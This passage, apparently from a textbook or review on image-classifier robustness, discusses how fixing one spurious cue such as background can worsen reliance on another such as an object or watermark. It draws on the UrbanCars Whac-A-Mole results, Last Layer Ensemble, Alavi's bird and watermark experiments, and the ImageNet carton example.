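The developer can reduce the problem by trying fewer settings and labelling more rare examples for validation. If a classifier gets two out of two images right, its true accuracy on the group could still be as low as 22%, at a one-sided 95% confidence level. If it gets 80 out of 100 right, the usual 95% confidence interval runs from about 72% to 88%. The constructed collection has only 10 photos in each rare group, so the developer would have to collect new photos or make them by editing, and keep them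 out of training.

### When one cue replaces another

A classifier can pass every test for the repaired cue and still fail because of a second one. Li, Evtimov and colleagues (2023) studied this in *A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma* with UrbanCars, a dataset they made by pasting cars and other objects onto backgrounds. The task is to tell urban cars, such as sedans, from country cars, such as trucks. In the training photos, the background (such as an alley or a forest road) matches the type of car 95% of the time, and so does an object beside the car (such as a fire hydrant or a cow). The two cues are independent within each class, so both fail to match the car in only 0.25% of the photos.

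The researchers tested several repair methods with labels for one cue, the other or both. The table shows the results for subsampling and for a method they developed. The first column of results weights the groups as in the training data. The other three are calculated from the accuracy drops reported in the paper.

| Training | Usual mixture | Only the background misleads | Only the object misleads | Both mislead |
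|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 97.6% | 82.3% | 86.4% | 28.4% |
| Subsampling by object | 93.1% | 32.9% | 95.6% | 30.7% |
| Subsampling by background | 92.6% | 93.9% | 56.2% | 56.8% |
| Subsampling by both | 71.1% | 66.4% | 70.8% | 64.8% |
| Last Layer Ensemble | 96.7% | 94.6% | 94.0% | 90.8% |

Balancing the objects solved the problem with misleading objects but made the problem with misleading backgrounds worse. When only the background was misleading, the drop in accuracy relative to the usual mixture grew from 15 points to 60. Balancing the backgrounds solved the background problem but made the object problem worse. In either case, a developer who knew about and tested for only the balanced cue would have seen a successful repair. Deep Feature Reweighting showed a milder form of the same pattern. When it had labels only for the objects, the drop for misleading backgrounds grew from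 15 points to 19.

Knowing both cues helped, but the smallest groups were so rare that subsampling kept only about 1% of the photos. Accuracy on the usual mixture fell to 71.1%.

Methods that guess the groups from a network's early mistakes also had trouble, because networks learn the cues at different times. After one pass through the training data, the network's answers matched the background in 82.6% of the validation photos and the object in 60.6%. After a second pass, the two percentages were almost equal. A method that uses mistakes from the first pass therefore mostly finds the background cue, and may make the network rely more on the object.

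Li and colleagues propose Last Layer Ensemble, which trains a separate last layer for each kind of altered photo, such as photos with swapped backgrounds. Another layer estimates which alteration a new photo resembles and weights the last layers' answers accordingly. The method needs no group labels, but the developer has to know what kinds of cue there are and how to alter them.

Alavi's simplified model suggests another explanation for these results. The network may rely on the background no more than before, but no longer use a correct object to offset a misleading background. If so, accuracy on the worst group, photos where both cues mislead, should not fall. The UrbanCars results fit this prediction. Worst-group accuracy rose in every row, though only from 28.4% to 30.7% when subsampling balanced the objects. Such a small rise suggests that losing the object cue does not fully explain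 the subsampling result. Subsampling also discarded about 90% of the photos, which may have made the cars harder to learn and increased the network's reliance on the background.

Alavi then tested the prediction on photos of birds with two cues, the background and a watermark.

| Cues repaired | Only the background misleads | Only the watermark misleads | Worst-group accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 91.9% | 97.3% | 66.5% |
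| Background | not given | 93.5% | 93.4% |
| Watermark | 86.2% | not given | 85.8% |
| Both | not given | not given | 98.2% |

Each single repair lowered accuracy by a few points in the group where the other cue was misleading, but worst-group accuracy rose every time. So a developer should not undo a repair just because one group has got worse, since the drop is a sign that another cue remains.

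The evidence from ordinary photos is more mixed. Li and colleagues also studied the Chinese watermark on ImageNet's carton photos. When they put a similar watermark on every validation photo, a standard network's accuracy fell from 76.1% to 49.4%. Training on photos with altered textures, to reduce reliance on texture, made the watermark problem slightly worse. With this training, adding the watermark raised accuracy on cartons by 36 points instead of 30. This is far less convincing than the changes in UrbanCars, because each class has only 50 validation photos and the difference amounts to three of them.

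Later work has not settled how cues interact. *MiMu* (2025), which introduces a method for reducing reliance on several cues at once, says the effects of their interactions are unknown. *Inference Dynamics* (2026) removed the two UrbanCars cues separately and corrected for the background more completely than for the object, perhaps because the network's internal features for the object are more entangled with those for the car.

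Repairing many cues does not protect against the rest either. When Alavi planted eight cues and repaired four, accuracy fell by an average of 42 points on photos where only some of the other four were misleading. Alavi therefore recommends reporting accuracy for every combination of misleading cues. Two cues have 4 combinations, but eight have 256, and a developer could get photos for all of those only by adding and removing the cues artificially.
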